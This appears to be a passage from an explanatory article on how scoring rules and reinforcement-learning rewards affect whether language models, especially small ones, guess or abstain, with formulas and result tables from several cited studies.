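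OpenAI proposes subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold $t$ in the question. Answering then pays if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer when its confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. (OpenAI's paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3.) The AA-Omniscience index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so its threshold is 50%.

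A benchmark doesn't train a model by itself, so this argument assumes that developers choose their training to raise benchmark scores. There is more direct evidence for the effect of the reward. In an early experiment reported by Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, models trained with reinforcement learning got either 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise, or a reward with a penalty for errors that depended on the stated threshold. The test score gave $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, with thresholds of 60% and 80%:

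| Model | TriviaQA, no penalty in training | TriviaQA, penalty | Natural Questions, no penalty in training | Natural Questions, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.136 | −0.004 | −0.186 | −0.004 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | −0.371 | −0.034 | −0.498 | −0.043 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.133 | +0.034 | −0.347 | −0.037 |

When trained without a penalty, all three models scored far below zero, the score they would have got by never answering. Training with a penalty removed most of that shortfall, but only the 14B model scored above zero, and only on TriviaQA.

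OpenAI's SimpleQA results for gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini also show how much the scoring rule can matter. The last three rows here apply different penalties to the published percentages:

| SimpleQA, per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
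| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini comes out ahead only if a wrong answer costs less than about 0.04 points. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini scores below zero with a penalty of 1, because just 46% of the answers it gave were right. By that standard it should have abstained more often still.

### Small models and their limits

Small models have more gaps in their knowledge and so more occasions to guess. OpenAI argues that they may nevertheless recognize their limits more easily. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate its confidence. Calibration also takes much less computation than accuracy. A model that correctly answers 5% of the questions on some topic, and gives every answer 5% confidence, is perfectly calibrated and would abstain on all of them under any of the thresholds above.

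A small model also loses fewer correct answers by declining to answer. If it can answer 5 out of 100 questions correctly and a larger model can answer 40, that is how many correct answers each loses by declining all 100. This may help explain results like the low hallucination rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku, although the model's size is unknown.

OpenAI's argument works best for subjects a model has learned nothing about. Small models have often learned only part of a fact, such as a paper's title but not its year, and then they face the same problem as the larger model that has learned a little Māori. On Natural Questions, Qwen3 1.7B scored slightly better than Qwen3 14B after training with a penalty, which fits the argument. But the smaller model had some supervised training first and the larger one had none, and Terven and colleagues warn against attributing differences between the models to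 their size.

Another way to measure self-knowledge is to show a model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Terven and colleagues used P(True), a method from a 2022 study by Kadavath and others that compares the model's probabilities for the words "True" and "False". Given a right and a wrong answer to different questions, Qwen3 14B rated the right one higher 78% of the time on TriviaQA and 65% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 50% by chance. The probes that Orgad and colleagues applied to smaller models did about as well on trivia. The methods and questions differ too much to compare the model sizes, but small models can evidently tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, though far from perfectly.

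### Confidence after tuning

Two charts in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 show how training can affect the match between a model's probabilities and its accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the four options matched how often it was right. They matched much less well after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 isn't a small model, so the charts are only suggestive evidence about small models.

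The formula for reward training makes such a loss unsurprising. Suppose a model gives 1923 a probability of 60% and 1931 a probability of 40%, and its first choice is right 60% of the time on questions that look similar to the model. A correctness reward then gives the first choice 0.6 points on average and the second 0.4. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the first choice by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, so its probability rises to 92%. The model will get more answers right, but its first choice is still right only 60% of the time, so its probabilities now greatly overstate how reliable its answers are.

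More recent evidence from small models is mixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B with a correctness reward. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points across three sets of questions. For Llama, several of the model's own confidence signals often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, while most of the changes for the two Qwen models were modest. A new probe trained on the tuned model's hidden states remained fairly reliable, so the hidden states still seem to contain information about correctness even where the output probabilities had become misleading. Because these experiments rewarded correctness, they may not reflect what ordinary preference tuning does to a small model.

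### Paying for "I don't know"

The obvious remedy is to reward abstention during training. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" earns $a$, answering pays when $p-(1-p)>a$, or

$$p>\frac{1+a}{2}$$

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried several values of $a$ with two small instruct models. They used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with four answers and "I don't know" as a fifth option. The figures for each model are the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

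| Reward for abstaining | Confidence above which answering pays | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The first row matches the formula's prediction, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time and abstaining can't do better than that. Granite goes from almost never abstaining to abstaining on most questions as the threshold rises from 37.5% to 50%. Its accuracy before training was 47%, so this is roughly how a model would behave if it assigned about the same confidence to all its answers. It kept some ability to choose which questions to answer, because 71% of the answers it still gave were right.

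Qwen3 4B did better at the highest reward, but it also lost many right answers. Before training, and without the option to abstain, it got 67.5% of questions right and 32.5% wrong. After training, it gave 22 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and about 20 fewer right ones. With a penalty of one point per error, its score would rise only from 35 to 38. The test had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance. The two models also come from different companies, so comparing them is poor evidence about the effect of size.

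A model also has to abstain sometimes before training can reward it for doing so. On open-ended maths problems, Granite wrote "I don't know" in 0.03% of its answers, and reinforcement learning alone never taught it to abstain. Jha and colleagues could teach it by starting with SFT, with 30% of the reference answers replaced by "I don't know". Granite then abstained on 39% of the problems and got 35% right, down from 50% before any of this training.

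TruthRL, a method that scores a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, worked better on questions with short factual answers. Zhang and colleagues applied it to their three models. After training, Qwen2.5 7B attempted 73% of TriviaQA questions but only 20% of those in PopQA, whose subjects are more obscure, so it had learned to abstain more where it knew less. Averaged over all models and datasets, 84% of the questions that the trained models declined were ones they had got wrong before training, and the other 16% were ones they had got right.

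To separate better answers from better abstention, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate among the answers a model gives:

$$r=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the error rate before training, when the model answers every question, $c$ is the share of questions answered after training, $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of errors corrected per answer given, and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the model used to get wrong. Suppose a model starts with 40 right and 60 wrong answers out of 100. It learns to decline 50 questions, 42 of which it used to get wrong, and corrects 5 of its other errors. It now gives 37 right and 13 wrong answers, an error rate of 26%. The user sees 47 fewer wrong answers but also 3 fewer right ones, because the model corrects 5 answers but declines 8 questions it used to get right.

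TruthRL gave developers surprisingly little control over how cautious the model became. By the formula above, abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 should set the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. But Qwen2.5 7B answered 74%, 73% and 73% of TriviaQA questions, and the share answered varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. This may be partly because GRPO scales rewards within each group of samples. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the scaled rewards are the same whether abstaining earned −0.5 or +0.5, so the exact reward matters only in groups that also contain a right answer. Such groups are common in multiple choice, where a lucky guess is likely, which could explain why the reward had so much more effect on the medical questions.

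Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline questions that nobody could answer as posed, such as one that asks for $x^2+y$ without defining $y$, and to explain what is missing. They report that it handles these questions about as well as much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. On answerable questions, however, the reward was −1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. When the model lacks a fact, this reward therefore favours guessing even more strongly than an ordinary test does. A small model can evidently learn to spot a defective question, but that is weak evidence that it can learn to spot a gap in its own knowledge.

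### Answer first, check afterwards

The alternative is to let the model answer everything and have a separate filter withhold any answer whose estimated confidence falls below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues combined this filter with training that rewards correct answers and treats "I don't know" as an error, which encourages guessing. At the same filtering rate, the extra training lowered the share of wrong answers in 81 of 90 comparisons with the original model, by 3.6 points on average.

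With a probe as the filter, this method also had an error rate 1.5 points lower on average than TruthRL's when both answered the same share of questions. The advantage came from Qwen3 8B, where it was 5 points. TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on the other two models. The more practical difference is that a developer can move the threshold without retraining the model.

Terven and colleagues tested a filter on Qwen3 14B. They trained a separate copy of the model to judge answers, using 8,000 of the original model's answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and set the thresholds at 65% and 85%. The table gives the outcomes per 100 questions, averaged over both thresholds and calculated from the published rates:

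| Who decides whether to answer | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong | Natural Questions, right | Natural Questions, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model, told the threshold | 45 | 34 | 15 | 42 |
| A filter using calibrated P(True) | 16 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| The trained filter | 26 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Telling the original model to abstain below a stated confidence wasn't enough. The trained filter removed nearly nine out of ten wrong answers on TriviaQA, but it also withheld about 19 right answers per 100 questions. Exact matching probably overstates the number of wrong answers in every row, because a partial human review found that some answers marked wrong were correct.

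Terven and colleagues found no clear improvement from reinforcement learning on the model itself across the changes they tried. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% made one trained model answer only 2 percentage points fewer TriviaQA questions, so it had hardly learned the behaviour that OpenAI's proposed scoring is meant to encourage.

The filter also transferred poorly to Natural Questions, which it had not seen in training. It gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the P(True) filter, but under the penalties for those thresholds, it still scored slightly below a model that always abstains.
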